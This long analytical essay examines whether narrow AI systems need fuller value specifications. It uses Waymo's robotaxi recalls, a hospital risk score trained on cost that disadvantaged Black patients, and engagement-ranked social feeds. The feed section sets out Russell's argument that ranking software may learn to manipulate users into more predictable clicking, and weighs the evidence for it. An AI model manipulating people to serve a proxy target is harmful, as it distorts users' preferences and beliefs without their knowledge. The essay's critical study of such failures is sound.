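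A model's effects outside its task depend as much on what it has access to as on what it is able to do. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent email can't defraud anyone with it if its only output is a path for the car to follow. In some Waymo taxis, a separate model, Gemini, answers passengers' questions and adjusts the cabin settings. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo adds Gemini for all riders and reveals custom 5nm chip* that Gemini has no control over the driving or the route. If a company connected the two systems, its engineers would have to consider what passengers could make the car do by talking to it.

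The older approach could also benefit from general models. A rule about distances would let a taxi drive past the burning vehicle, since the lane is clear and no collision is imminent. Engineers could add rules for fires, fallen power lines and floodwater, but a model with general knowledge of these hazards may recognise the danger before anyone has written the rule.

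## The safety record and the recalls of robotaxis

By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with no human driver. The company reported that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The cars' software has no full value specification. If the figures hold up, they are probably the best evidence yet that driving software does not need one.

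The distance is about nine times the 30 million miles that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set as a minimum. The comparison with human drivers is harder to judge because Waymo supplies the data on its own cars and chose the human benchmark, and because the result depends heavily on what counts as a crash. California's utilities commission counts any contact, however minor. By that measure, Waymo had 201 collisions in the state in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, as Hubbard reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). That was the lowest rate in the seven quarters of data the commission has published in this form.

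In July 2026, an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, compared 50 million miles driven by Waymo's cars in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Austin between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same cities and years. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the human drivers' 4.06. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* adds that Waymo had 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries and 85 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes.

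To make the two sets of records comparable, the researchers started with 736 reported crashes involving Waymo's cars and kept only the 22 per cent they judged serious enough for a police report. They also left out crashes that happened while a person was driving the car. The remaining 64 crashes, over 50 million miles, give the rate of 1.28 per million miles. The human figure is less certain, because roughly half of all crashes and a third of injuries are never reported to the police. The researchers counted human crashes only if the police had recorded them, but counted any Waymo crash that the police could have recorded, so the comparison probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

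The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small enough that a few more or fewer crashes could have changed the result, so it is weak evidence either way of how well the cars drive there. The spread among the other three cities suggests that a company can't assume its average will hold in the next city.

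The study's data end in 2024, before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public and released the software that caused its trouble with school buses. Eric Teoh, the study's lead author, warned that the current data collection system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale ...".

Even so, a reduction this large in two separate comparisons strongly supports the narrow argument where crashes are concerned. But crashes are the easiest harm to specify. A car that drives past a school bus while children are getting off raises the crash rate only if it hits one of them, so the recalls and investigations are a better place to look for harms that the crash rate leaves out.

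### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be about to cross. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street toward the right side of such a bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and away along the other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

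By late November, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office. In one, Michigan Public (2025) reported, a student was still in the road. *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* (Posky) gives later counts of 20 in Austin and at least six in Atlanta. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, Waymo refused because it believed an update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

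Waymo explained the cause in the recall report it filed on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a rule about stopping for school buses, and the cars detected the buses well enough to slow down or stop. The software also had a feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, which included public buses and school buses. A release from August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do next. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus, and the car drove on to get out of its way.

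Two sensible rules conflicted, and the software gave priority to the wrong one. No rule was missing, and poor perception was not the main cause. A driver who knew why the bus had stopped would hardly have noticed a conflict, because a bus that is letting children off isn't trying to get past anyone. In that sense, the software did not represent the rule's purpose. Waymo's engineers could still fix it without adding any account of why children matter. They changed the priorities so that the car stays stopped for a bus with flashing lights instead of moving out of its way.

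The timing is at least as worrying as the conflict. The feature for making way had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour, until a change to a different component triggered it. If an operator had carefully studied in July how its cars behaved around school buses, its findings would have been outdated by mid-September, when the new release was in wide use.

The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which had received the update between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions resulting from the fault. The Austin district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said its updates were in place. Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update, but that would not explain a later incident.

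On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), uses video to reconstruct what followed. Three cars overtook the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed. The worker answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, followed by the car behind it.

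The immediate cause was human error. The software had stopped and asked for help, as a cautious designer would want. But its perception was probably weak too, since it should have had little need to ask in clear weather, when the bus had its red lights on and both arms extended.

Six vehicles passed the bus, and five of them were other passenger vehicles, apparently driven by people. Those drivers presumably knew what a stop arm is for, and presumably neither they nor the remote worker wanted to hurt a child. This is a problem for the view that safe driving requires a machine with a fuller understanding of human values, because several people who had that understanding made the same mistake within a minute or so. They may have been inattentive or in a hurry, which better values would not have prevented.

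It does not excuse Waymo, however. Waymo can update its whole fleet in two weeks, while a city can't retrain all its drivers that quickly, so people can reasonably expect Waymo to eliminate a known fault. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether Waymo had eliminated this one. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix.

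Most of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but that may be less serious than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the new inquiry, and the fleet grew during that year. Most of the incidents could fall in the longer period even if each car passed buses far less often than before. The blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that outsiders can't calculate the rate, because NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents out of its public filing. It adds that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. It's unclear whether the repair worked, but if that record holds through the school year, it will support the view that engineers can repair such faults one at a time.

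In the one confirmed injury to a child near a school, a Waymo car hit a child who ran across a street in Santa Monica from behind a double-parked SUV on 23 January 2026. The child had minor injuries. According to NHTSA (2026), the crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful human driver might have driven much more slowly there, or might have hit the child harder. If the car was going too fast for the conditions, an engineer could add a more cautious setting for streets near schools at certain hours, once someone has thought of it.

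### Floods and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it had no rule to stop for such water on faster roads, so the car slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) calls this an interim remedy and says that Waymo was still developing the final one.

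Waymo's cars had much more trouble with road works. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closed for ongoing work. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 cars.

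NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for the defect, but not how often each applied. Either the software did not recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second resembles the school-bus fault. Changing lanes to avoid something ahead is a sound rule except when people are working in the lane the car enters. The update improved recognition, changed the priorities, and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone.

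These incidents also show that driverless cars are more likely than a similar number of human drivers to make the same mistake at around the same time. One human driver may miss a closure sign, but seven are unlikely to drive through a line of cones on the same day. Cars running the same program share its faults, so a road crew that has just seen one car make the mistake should expect others to repeat it. The average crash rate doesn't show this clustering, which matters a great deal to people who work on the road.

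Closed-lane incidents continued after the June update. Waymo's November filings list eight between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). In the last, three cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars in stages, then barred Waymo from all the state's freeways from 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated incursions into places where people were working. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, writes that Waymo must show its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before it may return to the freeways. Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt,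 and soon took its cars off freeways in the rest of the country too.

Of the failures in Waymo's record, this one most weakens the claim that a system's makers can fix it case by case. Waymo had two warnings in spring, a recall, a software update and a summer to prepare, and its cars still drove into closed lanes in the autumn. The mistakes may have become rarer per mile, but the number of incidents alone can't show that.

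Yet the failures stayed much the same after each repair, whereas in Yudkowsky's story of the burning building they become stranger. The rule that a car should keep out of closed lanes is easy to state, and no one disputes it. The hard part is getting software to recognise a closed lane from cones, signs and lorries that every crew sets out a little differently, and to give the closure enough weight when something else on the road looks dangerous. That is mostly an engineering problem, and a more complete theory of human values would not help a car that mistakes a row of cones for roadside clutter.

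### Police officers

A day after the incident near Burlingame, a Waymo car met a "traffic break" on Highway 280 in San Francisco. In this manoeuvre, police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, usually so that someone can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo car tried to overtake and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

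In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan describes the first traffic break he encountered after moving to California. He had never heard of the practice and was confused, but he slowed down and stayed back because a police car swerving ahead of him with its lights on was a clear sign not to pass. He argues that driving depends on social behaviour as well as rules. People wave each other through junctions, read faces, and work out who goes first when the signals fail.

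His is the best example in Waymo's record of a failure to grasp what a rule is for. An officer who weaves across a freeway creates a temporary rule that appears on no sign, and drivers have to infer it from what the officer seems to want. Engineers can and probably will add a rule for traffic breaks now that they have seen one go wrong. But other improvised signals will come up, and a human driver can usually work out a new one at first sight. The general knowledge that Waymo's vision-language model should supply might help, but the incident happened almost a year after Waymo had described that model.

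In another failure, a Waymo car was following the hand signals of an officer directing traffic at a junction when something briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The software seems to have treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of sight, whereas a person would assume it still applied if a van drove between them. The problem lies partly in perception, because the car lost track of the officer, and partly in the task specification, which apparently didn't define how long a signal lasts.

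Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over hand signals for directing traffic. Each covered all 4,488 of its driverless cars. Waymo had finished the update for hand signals on 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on a remedy for closed lanes. In the meantime, the cars stay off freeways.

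Hogan lists other unsolved problems. A person who isn't a police officer may wave a car through a red light, or an officer may send it down a detour that ends on a freeway it is not allowed to use. He expects companies to fix these problems one by one as they come up, much as human drivers learn, and he seems content with that. This is a reasonable way to improve a car that rarely hits anything, as long as the mistakes do little harm, but one of them might injure a road crew working behind the cones.

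### Shrinking the operating domain

Waymo first responded to its cars' failures on flooded roads and in closed lanes by no longer driving in those conditions. Its engineers did not need to understand or repair the fault first. Being able to do this is the main practical advantage of a narrow system over an agent that can act anywhere.

Restricting the cars has a commercial cost, which gives a company a motive to restrict them late and briefly. Waymo halted freeway driving in May. According to its recall report, cars began to return on 25 June, but Hubbard dates the return to the end of July and says access came back gradually. He calculates that California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9 per cent below June, then rose to about 357,000 in September. He thinks the dip fits the freeway pause, although other things may have contributed.

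In Austin, Waymo declined to use the same remedy. Keeping its cars off the road for a few hours on school days would have prevented most encounters with school buses while engineers checked the fix. The company judged the fix sufficient, and its cars passed more school buses in January. In California, the state imposed the restriction despite the company's plan to keep driving on freeways. Regulators may therefore have to impose the remedy when companies are unwilling to use it.

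Restricting where robotaxis drive also works only if the operator can describe the dangerous conditions in advance. A map can exclude freeways or roads that flood in heavy rain. But the operator can't predict at which junctions a lorry will hide a police officer from the car, so Waymo had to change the software for that.

### What a whole fleet does

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic signals across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. The company had to take them off the road. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* attributes the stoppages to cars that could not operate without working signals. Waymo said instead that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and that so many requests arrived at once that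 the replies came late.

If Waymo is right, the fault arose only because many cars waited for help at once. An inspector who watched one car wait half a minute for advice at a dark junction would approve of its caution. But when hundreds of cars wait for the same small group of people, the streets jam. The cars often need help even on ordinary days. Hubbard reports 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1,760 a day, and the number rises with the miles driven.

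A better task specification could probably have prevented much of this. Engineers could let a car cross a dark junction without confirmation if traffic is light, or have it pull over somewhere harmless while it waits. They could also limit the cars in service to the number that remote staff could handle in an emergency. But a company would think of these rules only if it had considered how a blackout would affect the whole fleet.

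Empty driving is a slower effect. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and about 16 million of those miles (47.9 per cent) were without a passenger, up from 41.1 per cent in the previous quarter. Rides fell by 3 per cent from one quarter to the next while total miles rose by 18 per cent, so most of the additional driving was empty. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, that cars may have been preparing to serve new areas, or that the partial return to freeways left them badly distributed, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

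Not all of this empty driving is new or harmful. Taxis with human drivers also cruise for fares and drive empty to pick people up, and a growing company may waste miles at first and then improve. The share of Waymo's miles with a passenger had earlier risen from 45 to about 58 per cent as the service matured. To judge the service's effect on traffic, a city needs to know how much traffic there would have been without it, and it cannot work that out from Waymo's mileage.

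In *Projecting Travelers into a World of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Harb and colleagues gave households in the San Francisco Bay Area a free chauffeur for 60 hours over one week to simulate owning a self-driving car. People could work or rest during trips and send the car on errands without them. The researchers tracked the travel of 13 people during that week and the weeks before and after it. With the chauffeur, their vehicles travelled 83 per cent farther, and the participants made more long trips and more evening trips. In a later experiment with 43 households around Sacramento, the distance rose by about 60 per cent. More than half of that increase came from trips with no household member in the car, and people used public transport much less.

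These numbers probably exaggerate the long-run effect. The chauffeur was free and a novelty, and participants had a reason to use the service heavily because they knew it would end in a week. The first sample was also tiny. And a taxi, unlike a household's own car, charges for each ride, which gives people a reason to travel less. But some increase in travel is plausible, since people do more of something when it becomes easier. The experiments found this effect without using any self-driving cars, so a city that wanted to know about it could have begun planning years ago.

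A driving specification can do very little about extra travel. Each trip may be safe, legal and exactly what the passenger asked for, and a car that refused to make it because the roads were busy would be failing at its task. Empty miles are a little easier to reduce, because the software that sends cars to passengers could penalize each one. That would make people wait longer, and Waymo has no obvious reason to choose the balance that suits the city unless it is charged for empty miles.

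The city needs data to do that. California's reporting rules revealed the rise in empty miles within a few months, while the fleet was still small compared with the state's traffic. The case for relying on institutions requires this kind of early detection. However, the published files omit the number of trips in each neighbourhood, so outsiders can see that the cars are driving empty but not which streets they are crowding.

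## A hospital risk score that predicted cost

Many narrow systems do much less than a driverless taxi. They take in someone's records and output a number, and people or office procedures act on that number. Such a system cannot block a junction or act outside its task, so if a limited task specification is enough for any system, it should be enough for this kind.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagined a system of this kind, a mortgage screener that is not given applicants' race. When a rejected applicant sues, the bank argues that the software therefore cannot discriminate. Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought an auditor might find the real cause among the inputs if the software were a simple decision tree.

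In the best-known real case, the software also did not use race as an input. The problem came from what its developers had trained it to predict, so checking its inputs would not have revealed it.

### From need to cost

American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software that scores patients' risk to help choose who gets a place. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used commercial scores. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied scores of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

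The software used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. If a score was above the 55th percentile, the patient's doctor received background information and a prompt to consider enrolment.

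The hospital wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. No database contains that information, because it depends on how each patient would fare with and without the extra care, so hospitals assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Need is also hard to measure, so the developers trained the software to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Cost was a *proxy target*, a measurable quantity that developers train a system on in place of what people care about.

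Predicting cost seemed reasonable because sicker people receive more care on average, insurers already record what that care costs, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used scores, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

But cost reflects the care people receive, and Black patients received less care than equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. The difference was still $1,144 after controlling for the specific illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, work and child care, that many Black patients trust the health system less, and that some doctors treat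 them differently. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one would expect if they often got care late.

### Two patients with the same illnesses

An invented example shows how this affects the score. Carol and Ruth both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia. Carol lives near the hospital and sees two specialists, and her care cost $9,000 last year. Ruth works shifts and has no car, so she missed several appointments, and her care cost $7,200. The $1,800 difference is about the average gap in the study.

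Suppose the software predicts that each woman will cost as much next year as she did this year, and the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000. Carol gets a nurse and Ruth does not. If Ruth keeps missing appointments, her bills will again come to about $7,200, and the developers will conclude the software was right about her. If each further illness adds $1,000 to a patient's costs, Ruth would need a fifth illness to get the help Carol gets with four.

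Neither woman's race is an input to the software. It would score anyone who had received too little care the same way, but in the United States Black patients are more often in Ruth's position.

### Measuring the gap

Obermeyer and colleagues had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. They tested whether the score was *calibrated* across the two groups, meaning that patients with the same score had the same average outcome whatever their race:

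$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

Here $R$ is the risk score and $Y$ is the outcome it is supposed to predict. The two sides were nearly equal when $Y$ was cost but far apart when $Y$ was health. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. At the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

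A count of illnesses is an imperfect measure because someone who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. The researchers therefore also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. Among patients with the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This shows how large the disparity was, but it isn't a forecast of what better software would achieve, because the simulation used each patient's race and actual illnesses, which a race-blind predictor would not have had.

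Doctors did little to correct the score, although they presumably understood that the programme was for sick people. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Drawing names at random from patients with similar scores would have produced a figure of 18.3 per cent, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

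### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three new programs in the same way, without race as an input, and changed only the target. The table describes the patients whom each program placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Training target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
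| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training on illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The retrained program was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones. Making the original program more accurate would not have had this effect, because even a perfect predictor of cost would have scored Ruth below Carol.

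When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then trained the model to predict a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone, using the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

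Unlike in Yudkowsky's burning building example, where each new clause leads to another disaster, a single change here removed most of the measured disparity. The engineers did not have to describe everything that matters in a patient's life. However, the evidence comes from recalculated scores, and the study did not follow patients to see whether the new target improved their health.

The hospital still had to make a small value judgement. If it wanted only to save money, some kind of cost might have been the right target, though total cost was a doubtful choice because such programmes mainly prevent medical emergencies while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. If it wanted to help the sickest patients, it needed a measure of illness. Hospital administrators make decisions like this all the time without a theory of human values, as regulators would when choosing braking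 figures for driverless cars.

### Whether anyone could have found it earlier

The manufacturer could probably have found the fault before selling the score. It had the necessary data, since it confirmed the result once someone told it what to compare. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that Black patients received less care for the same level of need.

Several sensible checks would not have revealed the fault, though. Race was not among the inputs, so an auditor looking for it there would have found nothing. A comparison of predicted and actual costs would have shown that the score was about equally accurate for both groups. Because the software learned from a fixed set of past claims, it would also count as "non-strategic" under the theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

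Even counting the people selected from each group would have been misleading here, though it would have exposed the problem with the bank's screener. Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample and nearly 18 per cent of those who qualified automatically, so the score would have seemed to favour them. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* describes a common standard, demographic parity, which requires a system to select the same proportion of each group. Meeting that standard would have required selecting fewer Black patients for a programme that already excluded many who were sicker than the white patients it accepted.

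Comparing the health of patients with the same score revealed the problem. People would think to make that comparison only if they had asked what the score was for and whether cost was a good substitute for health. Those questions take only a modest understanding of the task, but the industry had settled on a measure of accuracy that didn't require it.

Unfortunately, outsiders could rarely have made this comparison, because companies usually keep such software secret. Obermeyer and colleagues had unusual access to the software's inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health. By the time they published, hospitals across the country were using the score. Outside scrutiny led to a repair, but only after many patients had probably missed out on extra care.

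### Later checks on medical software

In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested whether a much smaller sample could reveal a bad target. Its method, AEquity, compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness as possible targets. It could identify the least biased of the three using 3 per cent of the available data, a sample of 1,024 patients with equal numbers of Black and white patients. A hospital could collect that many records before using a score, but it would still have to come up with the alternative targets itself.

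A better target does not remove every disparity. Doctors in Europe use SCORE2 to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which is much closer than cost to what they want to know. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, also from 2025, cites Dutch analyses that found SCORE2 performs worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin. Its developers had calibrated it to the average risk in each of four European regions, which can be wrong for groups within a region. Doctors are advised to add their own judgement, but the American doctors' record suggests that this may not correct much.

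Human review seems to have changed more decisions in WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62 per cent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed them. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) takes these figures from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. The figures do not prove that the software was badly wrong, because its designers may have meant it to pass doubtful cases to people. But the vendors' pay depends partly on the savings from denials, which gives them a financial reason to prefer a target other than patients' needs.

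### American rules for clinical tools

A federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act now prohibits covered health providers from discriminating by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics through such software (AGORA, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*). In October 2025 a court struck down parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest remains in force.

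The rule also requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination. According to a letter from HHS, the federal health department, the duty to identify risks covers tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. The score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would be covered because it used age and sex. If its developers had removed them, the duty would apparently no longer have applied, even though predicting cost could have done the same harm. The general ban on discrimination would still have applied.

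It has become less clear how the government would treat unintended harm. In July 2026, HHS ended liability for "disparate impact" under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The department could previously act against practices with discriminatory effects, whatever their purpose. It now treats statistical disparities only as possible evidence of intent, and there is no sign that the score's developers intended to disadvantage anyone. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit aged-care providers, points out that the change applies only to Title VI. But the same office enforces Section 1557 and may become more reluctant to pursue unintended effects under that law too.

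Hospitals are also about to lose a source of information about predictive tools. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified health record software have had to manage the risks of each predictive tool they offer and give users 31 facts about it, including its intended use, its training data and how the developers validated it. In October 2026, the government finalized a rule that ends both requirements on 28 December. Officials argued that clinicians rarely read the information while treating patients, and that the requirements discouraged investment.

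Nonalgorithmic replies that the main readers were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety. They would probably have learned from the description of the validation that the developers of a score like the one in the 2019 study had tested it against cost. From the end of December, hospitals will have to know to ask for this information, which they can still require in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends.

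## Ranking posts by engagement

A social media feed learns from how people respond to the posts it shows them, so its output shapes the data it learns from next, whereas a hospital's risk score relies on bills that already exist. The feed is still a narrow system because it only puts posts in order. But billions of people use social media, and critics blame the ranking for making politics angrier.

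### How a feed puts posts in order

When someone opens the app, the software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and often some from accounts they don't. For each post, it predicts how likely this person is to respond in various ways. In April 2023, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest scores first:

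$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k P_k$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that the person engages with the post in way $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that kind of engagement. Engagement is a proxy target, as cost was for the hospital score.

Leaked documents show some of Facebook's weights. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that around January 2018, a like was worth 1 point, a reshare 5 and a text comment 15 to 30. The example below uses invented probabilities for three posts and assumes that the company raised a comment's value from 1 point to 15.

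| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reshare | Chance of a comment | Score if a comment is worth 1 | Score if a comment is worth 15 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A recipe | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| A friend's holiday photos | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| A row about a school policy | 5% | 2% | 6% | 0.21 | 1.05 |

The change reverses the order, moving the row about the school from last to first. Nobody at the company had to mention politics or anger, and the user's tastes have not changed.

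The software then records what people do with the posts, and engineers retrain the prediction model on those records. If many people argue under the school post, the new training data contains more evidence that such posts attract comments. It contains much less about the recipe, because fewer people scrolled far enough to see it.

### Russell's argument about changing users

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks a feed may also change the people who read it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that software built to maximise clicks will learn to manipulate people so that they become "more predictable in their clicking behaviour", and that this may be contributing to polarization and extremism in many countries. The software would only have to learn that certain sequences of posts tend to come before more clicks, without any concept of a person or a political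 party.

Suppose a woman opens 30 per cent of the posts she sees, so 100 posts bring 30 clicks. Suppose also that she would open only 10 per cent of strident political posts, but that seeing 20 of them would give her firm political tastes. She would then open half of all posts that matched those tastes. If the feed showed her the 20 strident posts and then 80 matching ones, it would get 2 clicks from the first group and 40 from the second, or 42 in total. If her new tastes raised her rate only to 35 per cent, the total would be 30, the same as before.

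A feed that picks each post for its chance of an immediate click would never show her the strident posts, because at first she is less likely to click on them than on the alternatives. So Russell's argument requires that the system optimise engagement over time, that posts can change people, and that people who have changed engage enough more to make up for the clicks lost in changing them. He offers no experiment, but researchers have gathered evidence on each premise.

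If he is right, ranking posts is more like Yudkowsky's burning building than like driving, and a rule against strident posts might not help for long.

### Whether feeds optimise over time

Twitter's ten predictions all concerned what a user would do with a single tweet. A score made from such predictions covers only short-term behavior, so ranking by it alone would not sacrifice clicks today to change how a user behaves later. This fits the view of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that binge viewing on Netflix was only a side effect.

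Companies, however, optimise over longer periods. They test different versions of a ranking on groups of users and look for the one that keeps people coming back. A version that happened to shift users into habits that brought them back more often would tend to win, and the company could adopt it without knowing why it won.

Facebook's managers also made changes by hand. Metz reported for CNN Business that in late 2017 people were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. That December, the company drew up a new points system called "meaningful social interactions", which it launched in early 2018.

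The premise is therefore partly true of the company and its software together. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so a short test would still reward only quick shifts. None of the large feed experiments found a feed that gave up clicks now to get more later, but none looked for one.

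### What people see

Milli and colleagues tried to separate the effect of Twitter's ranking from the effect of people's choices of whom to follow. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked each user about all of these tweets.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. If anger followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68 per cent of the newest ones. Users liked the ranked tweets only slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations), and they liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest political ones (−0.18).

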